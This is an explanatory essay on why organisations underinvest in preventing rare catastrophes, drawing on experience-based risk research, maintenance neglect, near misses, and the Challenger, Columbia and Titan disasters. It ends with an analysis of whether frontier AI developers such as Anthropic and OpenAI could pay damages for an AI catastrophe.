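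Better statistical methods can't fully solve the problem. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that, without further assumptions about how outcomes are distributed, no method can reliably estimate the probability of outcomes missing from a sample to within a given percentage of the true value. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk, but the true risk could be far lower. A firm with 300 clean plant-years can't tell from that record whether its yearly risk is 1 in 500 or 1 in a million. It needs other information, such as its engineers' knowledge of how the plant could fail.

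### Learning the odds by clicking buttons

Psychologists have tested how people choose when they have to learn the odds for themselves. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read a description of each gamble, including the probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons. Each click drew an outcome from the gamble behind that button, and students could click as often as they liked for free before choosing which gamble to play for money.

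One of the six problems resembles the decision whether to buy a safeguard. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 64 percent took the certain loss, compared with 28 percent of those who clicked. Each figure comes from just 25 students, but in all six problems the groups differed in the direction expected if people give rare outcomes less weight after learning from experience. The average difference was 36 percentage points. Compared with the true odds, the students who clicked seemed to give rare outcomes too little weight, and those who read descriptions seemed to give them too much.

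The students who clicked typically stopped after about 15 draws, or seven from each button. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10 percent chance of a loss has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the loss. Twelve students saw the 32-point loss less often than its true odds implied, and all of them took the gamble. Of the other 13, six took it. Students also seemed to give more weight to recent draws, since the second half of their draws predicted 75 percent of their choices and the first half only 59 percent.

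Hertwig and colleagues counted any outcome with a probability of 20 percent or less as rare. A manager at a plant with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident has a much less informative sample, with a 97 percent chance of never seeing one in a thirty-year career. The plant's neighbours are more like the students who read descriptions. If they read in a risk report that the plant could explode, they may worry too much while the manager worries too little. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this is why parents and doctors disagree about vaccines. Parents can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine, but few doctors have seen it happen.

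### Too few draws or too little attention?

People who have never seen a rare loss may ignore it simply because they don't know about it. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that this lack of knowledge explained almost the whole result. Prospect theory, a leading account of how people choose between gambles, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. Fox and Hadar found that most choices in the original data fitted the theory once they replaced the true odds with the frequencies each student had seen. They then repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen, so the students had neither forgotten the rare outcomes nor misjudged how often they came up.

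*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) removed the sampling problem by having people see every outcome. Students drew all the balls, one at a time, from two boxes of 100, and most of them kept a tally. One box offered a 10 or 20 percent chance of a large prize, and the other a much better chance of a smaller one. Only 38 percent chose the box with the rare prize, compared with 56 percent of students who read the odds instead of drawing. In a second experiment with repeated choices, people overestimated the probability of the rare outcome when asked, but still chose as if they were neglecting it.

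A later review partly supports both sides. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the difference between choices based on experience and choices based on description, but some of the difference remained when sampling error had almost disappeared. People also seemed to weight probabilities differently after experience when they chose between a safe option and a risky one, as a firm does when it considers buying a safeguard.

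Hardly any manager will have seen an accident that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, so the small sample is probably a bigger problem than any tendency to neglect rare losses that people already know about. Industry-wide statistics could help with the small sample, but they may help less with such neglect.

Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021), in *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, found that people can underweight rare events even when they have been told the odds. Groups of four played the same game repeatedly after reading the possible payoffs of each option and their probabilities. One option usually earned 2 points but had a 10 percent chance of losing 19. Players chose it 62 percent of the time, although it was worse on average than the most cautious option whatever the other players did. In a version without that option, players chose a gamble that usually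 earned 1 point but had a 2 percent chance of losing 60, and they did so 91 percent of the time. That result is harder to interpret because caution was the better choice in that game only if all four players were cautious.

Yechiam, Erev and Barron studied how people used a safety device in their own cars. As Plonsky and colleagues recount it, most people who bought new cars in Israel in the late 1990s paid extra for a radio with a detachable front panel, which made theft less likely. After two weeks, most had stopped detaching the panel. Some may have stopped for the sensible reason that it was more of a nuisance than they expected. But they had bought the radio because of what they knew about theft, and every day they returned to a car that nobody had broken into.

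If managers and workers behave similarly, a firm might buy a good safeguard and then fail to use it. A sea wall keeps working after everyone has stopped thinking about tsunamis, but a backup generator needs monthly tests, and each one that finds no fault, followed by a month with no emergency, makes the next seem less necessary. Warnings may wear off in the same way. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* suggests that a warning given early can work at first but lose its effect after many safe experiences.

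### Why nobody gets credit for prevention

Everyone can see when a manager gets a broken production line running again, but a manager who prevented the breakdown has nothing to point to. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from an engineer at a car company who made this complaint. The paper draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked, in industries including chemicals, oil and cars.

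In Repenning and Sterman's model, a plant's output depends on how many hours people spend producing and on its capability, meaning how much they get done in each hour. Capability declines unless people also spend time on maintenance, training and finding the causes of defects. When output falls below target, managers can push people to work harder, which helps immediately, or set aside more time for maintenance and improvement, which helps later, if it helps at all. Managers under pressure usually choose the first. Workers begin by giving up their breaks and evenings, and when those run out, they spend less time on maintenance.

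Output then rises, because the machines still work and nobody is stopping them for servicing. Repenning and Sterman call this the "grace period". After a while the machines begin to break down, output falls below target again, and managers push harder. Mechanics who used to service the machines now spend their time repairing them, which leads to more breakdowns.

For example, suppose a crew works 100 hours a week, 80 on production and 20 on maintenance, and makes one unit per hour of production. Its manager halves the maintenance, and output per hour then falls by 2 percent a month.

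| Time | Hours of production | Units per hour | Units per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 80 | 1.00 | 80 |
| Just after the cut | 90 | 1.00 | 90 |
| Six months later | 90 | 0.89 | 80 |
| A year later | 90 | 0.78 | 71 |

For almost six months the maintenance cut looks like a success. After a year, the crew would need 102 hours of production a week to make the original 80 units, which is more time than it has. Restoring the maintenance would immediately reduce output from 71 units to about 63 before output improved.

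The delay makes it easy for managers to learn the wrong lesson. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager who thinks workers are lazy demands more output, and it rises by the equivalent of six hours per person per week. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and four from skipped training and maintenance. The manager can't see where the hours came from, so the pressure seems three times as effective as it was. When output falls months later, the manager will probably blame it on the workers becoming lazy again.

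Companies stuck in this cycle come to depend on and promote people who are good in a crisis. A project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he had risen in the company by rescuing troubled projects. People like this may eventually run the company and favour others like themselves, so fewer and fewer of its leaders will have built their careers on prevention.

DuPont seems to have fallen into the trap. An internal comparison in 1991 found that it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best companies in the industry, yet its plants ran 10 to 15 percent less of the time. A team at DuPont built a computer model of the problem and turned it into a role-playing game in which employees ran a plant and saw within hours what happened when they neglected it. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at plants that adopted the programme and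 rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that did not. The plants that adopted it may have had better managers to begin with, so the programme may not account for the whole difference.

Pumps break often enough that a company can eventually discover its mistake. Mistakes in preventing catastrophes are harder to discover, because many of the safeguards contribute nothing to production. If workers stop testing an emergency valve, output will not decline six months later. The neglect may have no consequences until someone needs the valve, which at most plants may never happen.

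### Substitutes for missing accidents

A firm can still learn something from events that are more common than disasters. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, examined how organisations try to learn when they have very little experience to draw on. An organisation can study its few past events in more detail, or think through events that nearly happened or could have happened. March and colleagues caution that these methods might not produce valid knowledge, or even agreement about what an event meant.

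Precursor analysis makes this more exact by breaking an accident into steps that happen often enough to count. Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously about once every two years. A relief valve fails to open 1 time in 50, and when it fails, the emergency shutdown also fails 1 time in 10. The yearly chance of an explosion is then 1/2 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. Nobody could measure that by counting explosions at one plant, but the company can record pressure surges and test the valve. If poor maintenance raised the valve's failure rate to 1 in 10, the chance of an explosion would rise to 1 in 200. Fifty tests would then produce about five failures instead of one, so the company could discover the problem well before an accident.

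This method can give the wrong answer if it leaves out a step or treats failures with the same cause as independent. If a flood or power cut disabled both the valve and the shutdown system in 1 of every 100 pressure surges, the yearly chance of an explosion would be about 1 in 170, even though each system had passed its own tests. At Fukushima, a tsunami disabled safety systems across the plant.

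Near-miss reports help in a similar way. In the original example, a surge in which the valve fails but the shutdown works would happen only about once a century at one plant. If a hundred similar plants shared their reports, their staff would learn of nearly one a year. But this depends on people's willingness to report. Engineers at one company that Repenning and Sterman studied called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone hid defects in the hope that someone else's would come out first. Fewer near-miss reports could mean that a plant has become safer or that its workers have become more afraid of the boss. People also have to treat a near miss as a warning, which safety professionals do more readily than others, according to The Synergist's *Warning, or False Alarm* (2015).

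Other companies' disasters are the most direct evidence, and a firm can study them without suffering one itself. But managers can easily find reasons why a disaster elsewhere doesn't apply to them. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* notes that people who study a rare event tend to see many peculiar circumstances in it, which makes them less likely to learn from it, though active efforts to learn can help a lot. Companies also learn from others' apparent successes. Denrell (2003) pointed out that the organisations available to learn from are mostly survivors, so failures are underrepresented. If a hundred plants ran for twenty years with a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk, about 98 would have no accident, and a manager looking for ways to save money could visit any of them and conclude that extra safeguards were unnecessary.

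Simulation can let people experience a disaster without the damage. DuPont's game simulated the effects of neglected maintenance, and about 1,200 people had played it by the end of 1992. However, players can learn only from the failures that the designers thought to include. If a company's engineers have never considered a flood, its control-room exercises won't include one.

A firm can also reward safe behaviour on ordinary days, so that people don't need an accident to see its value. During the Covid pandemic, Plonsky and colleagues arranged for a contact-tracing app to save nursing-home workers a little time each day. The share using it more than tripled and stayed high for at least four weeks, though this was only one nursing home. Penalties for risky behaviour need more care. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020)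 found that a modest charge on one risky option made people safer but a large one made them less safe, probably because it drove some of them to a second risky option that carried no charge.

### When minor injuries are a poor guide

Many companies use minor injuries to measure safety because they happen often enough to count. But the injury rate helps a company estimate the risk of a catastrophe only if minor injuries and catastrophes have the same causes. Gloves and handrails prevent cuts and falls but have no effect on a corroded pipe. A company can also lower its injury rate by discouraging people from reporting injuries, or by moving time and money from the pipes to the handrails. Small leaks of flammable gas are a better measure, since a leak is often the first step towards an explosion.

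Injury rates and the condition of equipment sometimes improve together. BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the DuPont maintenance programme in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, but pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, and Repenning and Sterman report that safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their earlier level. But at BP's Texas City refinery, the injury rate improved while the equipment got worse. Anyone who saw only the injury figures would have thought both refineries were becoming safer.

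## How do warning signs come to be accepted as normal?

People can see evidence of a danger and still decide that it is nothing to worry about. In a 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people in an organisation get used to warning signs when no disaster follows. She called this the normalization of deviance.

Before Vaughan's book on the Challenger disaster, many people thought that managers at NASA, the American space agency, had knowingly gambled with astronauts' lives to stay on schedule. The dominant theory until then was groupthink, in which members of a group keep their doubts to themselves, according to the magazine *Astronomy*. Vaughan went through the records and concluded that nobody had broken a rule or knowingly gambled with lives, according to Psych Safety's summary, *The Challenger Launch Decision*.

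### The O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets in segments and sealed each joint between segments with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup. On that flight, hot gas blew past both O-rings in a joint of the right-hand booster.

The designers had not expected gas to damage the rings, but after some earlier flights engineers found rings that were partly eroded. They analysed the damage, decided the joint could tolerate it, and either made a small repair or accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. One fix was to add heat-resistant putty, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

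That first decision changed how engineers saw later damage. Once they had predicted some erosion, finding it again seemed to confirm that they understood the joint. When the erosion was slightly worse but the shuttle still landed safely, they widened the range they considered normal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after NASA lost a second shuttle, compares this range to an elastic waistband.

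In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights on the pad. Hot gas eroded a primary O-ring and reached the backup, which meant the joint had nearly failed. Engineers first took this as a strong warning, then discounted it, reasoning that the erosion was within their experience, the backup ring was undamaged, and such cold weather was unlikely to return to Florida. They knew they needed to test the rings in the cold, but the tests were never a priority.

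NASA officials even found the damage reassuring, because the erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in an experiment. They said the joint had "a safety factor of three". In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the presidential commission on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared this to a new bridge that cracks under its normal load. A crack a third of the way through a beam would mean that the bridge had already failed to perform as designed, not that it had a safety factor of three, and nobody could say how far the next crack would go.

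In an August 1985 memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, a Thiokol supervisor warned that the O-ring problem had recently become acute. But a month before the Challenger launch, NASA closed the entry for the O-ring joint in its problem-reporting system.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning was colder than for any previous launch. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. That evening, 34 people in three places discussed the recommendation by phone for two and a half hours.

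Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. The engineer Roger Boisjoly said the cold was "away from goodness" but had no data to quantify it. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion. Only the managers, not the engineers, voted, and they came back to say the launch could go ahead. When a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. Some of the engineers later testified that management's authority had intimidated them.

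The presidential commission found that NASA had required Thiokol to prove that launching was unsafe, when it should have asked for proof that launching was safe. This mattered because the engineers lacked the tests on cold O-rings that might have settled the argument, in part because everyone had treated O-ring damage as a minor problem for years.

The Challenger engineers could have made more of their data. They compared the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage but left out the flights without any. With every flight included, the four coldest launches all had damage, and only three of the many warmer ones did. Cherry, in *Challenger*, uses the case to teach students the danger of judging a trend from only some of the observations, drawing on a 1989 article by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. The statisticians estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was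 at least 13 percent at 31°F, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F. They already knew which joint had failed and that temperature was the variable to examine, which made the pattern easier to find.

### 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lowest. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

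The history of other rockets did not support such confidence. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature design and that exceptional care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

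Estimates for the shuttle's main engines, which worked properly on Challenger's last flight, differed just as widely:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure from the engines |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

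The managers gave the lowest odds of failure, but the estimate from the manufacturer's engineers was much closer to theirs than to the independent engineer's. Differences in technical understanding therefore don't fully explain the gap. People with more at stake in the engines' success tended to give lower odds of failure.

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before retiring the fleet in 2011. If the risk of loss had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been 39 percent. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not have shown which figure was right, since even at 1 in 100 there was a 79 percent chance of no losses in 24 flights.

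### How a standard moves

The same steps could happen in any organisation that reviews its own safety problems. Something departs from a standard, and people investigate, decide that the risk is acceptable and carry on. When no harm follows, they come to expect the departure, and they compare the next one with it instead of with the original standard.

Suppose a refinery's rule is to replace a pipe when its wall has worn down to 8 millimetres, and the pipe would burst at 4. At each inspection, engineers lower the limit by 5 percent on the grounds that the last pipe held. After five such decisions the limit is 6.2 millimetres, and after ten it is 4.8. The fourteenth decision allows a wall too thin to hold. No one approved a change of more than 5 percent, so a reviewer who compared each limit only with the previous one would have found nothing alarming.

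The rules for the shuttle's turbine blades changed in a similar way. NASA's original rule was that a part could run for a given time only if two samples had lasted twice as long without failing. Then cracks appeared in the blades of a fuel pump. NASA set the limit at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, a running time at which engineers had already found a crack. Finally, some people argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman acknowledged that this might turn out to be safe, but nobody knew whether cracks would always grow slowly enough.

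NASA's engineers and managers wrote down the O-ring damage, discussed it at formal reviews before each flight and signed the results. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan, who called this "an incremental descent into poor judgment". It differs from knowingly breaking a rule. A worker who switches off an alarm to save time knows that the rule forbids it and will probably hide it. Punishing rule-breakers would not have stopped what happened at NASA, and an auditor would have found the paperwork in order.

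Accepting a departure from a standard can be the right decision. Designers sometimes set standards stricter than necessary, and a firm that stopped work over every minor departure would spend too much on safety. The problem with the O-rings was that engineers could see the erosion but didn't know its cause. A ring that eroded without failing was some evidence that the joint could survive erosion, but it was also evidence that the joint didn't work as its designers thought.

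Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, described a related process in which nothing has to go visibly wrong. Success makes people more confident of further success, so engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, "fine-tune" the system, for example by cutting a safety margin they have never needed. Each adjustment lowers the chance of success, and the adjustments continue until there is a serious failure.

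Safeguards can erode for many years before an accident happens. Suppose a plant begins with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophic accident, and its managers trim the safeguards after every quiet year so that the chance rises by a fifth. After twenty years, the chance for the coming year is 1 in 26, but the probability that no accident has happened yet is 83 percent. Within thirty years, the probability of at least one accident is 71 percent. The first few cuts may even have been sensible if the original safeguards were excessive. But quiet years look the same whether or not the cuts have gone too far, so the managers can't tell from them when to stop.

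*Paradox of Success* found that, over ten years in the airline and trucking industries, the companies that had been most successful were the most likely to keep their old strategies after a radical change in their environment, and their performance suffered for it. In a laboratory version of the study, people who had done well were more confident in their current strategy and asked critics for less information. A good safety record might similarly make managers less interested in hearing from worried engineers.

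### Columbia

NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, and the shuttle fleet then flew 87 missions without another major accident. During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, and seven more astronauts died.

The shuttle's original design had allowed for neither eroded O-rings nor flying foam. Yet foam had come off one part of the tank, the left bipod ramp, on about 10 percent of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Engineers had come to see foam damage as something they could fix by replacing tiles between flights. In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last launch, a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers classified this as less serious than earlier cases and twice postponed the deadline for dealing with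 it, the second time until after Columbia's flight.

Sally Ride, a physicist and astronaut who served on the inquiries into both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, heard "echoes" of Challenger in the loss of Columbia. After the foam hit Columbia, engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which they could not do without the pictures. As in 1986, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, kept saying that foam was a maintenance problem, not a threat to the flight.

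Before Challenger, engineers had expressed growing worry in a series of memos, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no such series about foam. NASA had apparently come to accept the warning signs more fully before Columbia. It also lacked a systematic way to monitor trends, so it tended to review each piece of foam separately.

A second disaster with the same pattern supports Vaughan's theory, but the interpretation in the chapter that compares the two accidents is not an independent check on it. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote that chapter. The documents and decisions in the chapter are still good evidence.

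### When luck looks like success

Each eroded O-ring that held was a near miss, and so was the foam that hit a booster in October 2002. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people learn from such events or count them as successes. Students and people who worked for NASA rated a project manager whose space mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure through luck. They rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and clearly lower after the failure.

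In further experiments, participants decided whether to take a risk with a Mars rover. Everyone saw the same data on how often taking the risk led to failure, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group felt safer and was more willing to take the risk.

A near miss should often raise a manager's estimate of the risk, even though quiet years should lower it slightly. The relief valve on the vessel in the earlier example was expected to fail during a pressure surge about once a century, with one such failure in ten leading to an explosion. Suppose the manager gives the once-a-century estimate as much weight as a hundred years of records, and then the valve fails within five years, but the emergency shutdown works. The manager now has the equivalent of two failures in 105 years and should nearly double the estimated risk of an explosion, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 525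 a year. Someone who counts the event as a success for the shutdown system would lower the estimate instead.

*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found the same tendency with storms. People who learned that a house had escaped damage through luck were less inclined to protect it. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) reports that professional risk experts showed this tendency as well as the general public, so expertise may not do much to prevent it.

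How people respond to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. In a follow-up by the same three researchers (summary reproduced in Schneier 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*), people underestimated the danger when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The researchers found this among people with different levels of expertise, and in scenarios that included deepwater oil drilling. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". A resident whose house came through a storm untouched has had a resilient near miss. If a falling tree crushed the car in the drive, the near miss was a vulnerable one, and the resident may well leave before the next storm.

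Much of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices, and people facing real storms don't always behave the same way. Dow and Cutter studied evacuation in South Carolina in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state and Hurricane Fran threatened it soon afterwards. They looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which a false alarm makes people ignore the next warning, but didn't find one.

Some evidence also comes from companies. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley followed American airlines from 1990 to 2007, comparing each airline with its own record in other years. Airlines became safer after accidents, both their own and other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of serious danger. It would be easy to class an eroded O-ring found after a safe landing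 as the second kind of near miss. Airlines are closely supervised and have long experience of investigating incidents, so firms in other industries may learn even less.

### The Titan submersible

On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic. Stockton Rush, the chief executive and co-founder of its operator, OceanGate, had designed the vessel and was piloting it. He and four passengers died. After a two-year investigation, the U.S. Coast Guard blamed inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025).

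Rush most likely neglected the hull because he badly misjudged the danger. Limited liability and short tenure can't explain the neglect, since he went on the dives and his own life depended on the hull.

Normalization of deviance partly explains how warning signs come to be accepted. OceanGate's submersible Titan had reached the Titanic and returned safely on earlier dives. According to PortNews, the investigating board found that OceanGate had not looked into structural anomalies from earlier dives, and that off-season storage had probably weakened the carbon-fibre hull. OceanGate kept using a vessel that had behaved strangely but returned safely, much as NASA kept launching shuttles after O-rings were damaged on earlier flights.

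The case fits poorly in other ways. The hull was never certified, so OceanGate did not slowly drift away from an accepted standard. *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) reports that people repeatedly warned Rush. The board also described a workplace where managers suppressed safety concerns, whereas NASA's reviews recorded the O-ring damage openly. Titan may therefore be better evidence of one person's overconfidence than of an organisation growing used to danger. It does show that sharing the risk does not always make decision-makers careful.

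### Culture, pressure or hindsight?

Some critics think the idea of normalization of deviance makes disasters sound too much like innocent mistakes. NASA was trying to launch often on a tight budget. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers who saw the danger gave way to managers who had power over them. These critics think pressure to launch mattered more than a shared belief that the joint was safe.

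The two explanations make different predictions about problems that everyone recognised as serious. If the schedule always came first, NASA should have launched despite those too. Instead, it grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked metal parts that could clearly have destroyed it. That supports Vaughan, since managers seem to have accepted delays when they believed the danger was real. But pressure helps explain which dangers they believed in. NASA had little time or money to investigate problems it considered routine, so they continued to look routine. Vaughan's account also includes production pressure, along with "structural secrecy", the ways an organisation's layers keep people from learning what others know.

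Slater and Pomeroy (2024), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, object to explanations that concentrate on a single cause, such as normalization of deviance. They use two methods of analysing whole systems to examine how the different parts contributed. That is probably a better way to understand one accident in full, but it is less useful for predicting which other organisations are at risk, because the details of how the parts interact differ each time.

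Hindsight is a more serious difficulty. Engineers expected many anomalies on every shuttle flight and accepted most of them. Damage to the heat-resistant tiles was so common that NASA budgeted for repairs from the start. Investigators applied the label "deviance" to the two anomalies that each destroyed a shuttle. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to list all the anomalies NASA accepted, without knowing which ones led to disaster, and check whether gradually loosened standards predicted the dangerous ones. Feynman's objection to the O-rings comes closer to a test that people could apply in advance, which is whether anyone understands why an anomaly happens and how bad it could get.

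NASA is also a government agency rather than a firm, so Congress sets its budget, it has no shareholders, and it cannot go bankrupt. But Thiokol was a private company, and its managers overruled their own engineers after an important customer objected. There is also some evidence from other firms. UT Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes a study by Polidoro and colleagues, which found that companies concentrate on safety after a serious error, and that this somewhat reduces efficiency and innovation. As the effect of the error weakens, companies return to those other goals and eventually make another serious error.

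## Would AI developers and their leaders pay for a catastrophe?

Limited liability and short tenure seem at first to explain little about why frontier AI developers would underinvest in preventing catastrophes. Several of these companies are among the richest in the world or belong to one that is, and a rich company can pay for more of the harm it does. Founders still run several of them, and a founder is more likely than a refinery manager to be in charge when the harm happens.

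### A $20 billion test

Trout checked the first point by asking whether each developer could pay $20 billion in damages. That is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, since the largest policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, run to a few billion dollars each. Trout didn't mean it as an estimate of the harm AI could do.

The test used finances from around mid-2025. Google's owner Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $20 billion bill would not have bankrupted any of them. It could have bankrupted smaller developers such as the French company Mistral, which investors valued at about $6 billion. Investors valued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at $300 billion and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, at about $60 billion, but both were losing money. Trout thought they might be able to raise the $20 billion,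 unless the disaster scared investors away. xAI had little revenue, but its backer, Elon Musk, had a fortune of about $374 billion.

Trout concluded that judgment-proofness was not the industry's main problem, although Trout's earlier work and the law professor Gabriel Weil had both treated it as the main one. Trout doubts that Musk or OpenAI's Sam Altman would act much differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of an accident. Trout thinks the race for market share matters more.

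Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could gain from the compulsory insurance that Trout recommends, but it did not fund the research. The finding also weakens the best-known argument for compulsory insurance, so it doesn't clearly favor the company.

A more serious difficulty is that a company that passes the $20 billion test might still be unable to pay for the catastrophes that worry Trout, which include mass casualties and the failure of critical infrastructure. The figure does suit Trout's purpose, which was to find out how much insurers could help.

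### What victims could collect

Anthropic is now much larger than the test assumed. It sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, and the first day's closing price valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is almost thirty times the value Trout used. The offering raised about $81 billion, four times the $20 billion in the test.

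But victims could not collect $1.75 trillion. A company's market value is mostly what investors expect it to earn, and those expectations can change quickly. Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week and were about 45 percent above it by 4 December. The company's value therefore rose from less than $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion in roughly two weeks, though its cash and equipment had not grown by anything close to that amount.

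A catastrophe would reduce the company's value just when victims needed the money. Customers might drop the model that caused it, and the government might order it withdrawn. Trout notes that AI startups' assets are mostly software, know-how and staff. He adds that staff in California can leave for a competitor because the state does not enforce non-compete agreements. Staff who left would add nothing to what victims could collect, and few buyers would want software that had just caused a disaster.

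Victims would also have to share the failed company's remaining assets with its other creditors. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If the company failed, suppliers could claim for broken contracts. Suppose it had $50 billion left, owed victims $20 billion, and owed suppliers and lenders $200 billion. If all had equal claims, each would get about 23 cents on the dollar, and the victims would collect about $4.5 billion. Victims could therefore go largely unpaid even if the company had enough money to pay them in full on the day of the accident.

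AI developers do not yet make profits that could fill the gap. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024, and Trout cites a report that the company's projections implied a loss of as much as $14 billion in 2026. In December 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI's growth rate seemed to be stagnating, which could make it harder to raise money after an accident.

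Shareholders, however, could lose far more than victims collected. If a disaster made Anthropic's shares worthless, shareholders would lose the company's entire $1.75 trillion market value, even if only $50 billion was left for creditors. Shavell's model counts only a firm's current assets, and Trout objects that this leaves out future profits. A high market value gives shareholders a reason to want safety if they believe the danger is real, even though victims can't rely on it for compensation.

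### From $20 billion to $10 trillion

Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster, and a safeguard would halve it. The table shows how much the safeguard would save per year on average, depending on the size of the disaster and how much the company has to lose.

| Whose losses count | $20 billion disaster | $10 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | $10 million | $5 billion |
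| Company with $1.75 trillion to lose | $10 million | $875 million |
| Company with $100 billion to lose | $10 million | $50 million |
| Company with $5 billion to lose | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

Only the smallest company has too little reason to buy the safeguard in the $20 billion case, but all three have too little reason in the $10 trillion case. Even the company with $1.75 trillion would turn down a safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and prevented $5 billion a year in expected losses.

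Harm of $10 trillion is about a third of what the American economy produces in a year. Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, so together they could cover only about a ninth of the harm. Alphabet, the richest of the developers' parent companies when Trout wrote, would also fall far short.

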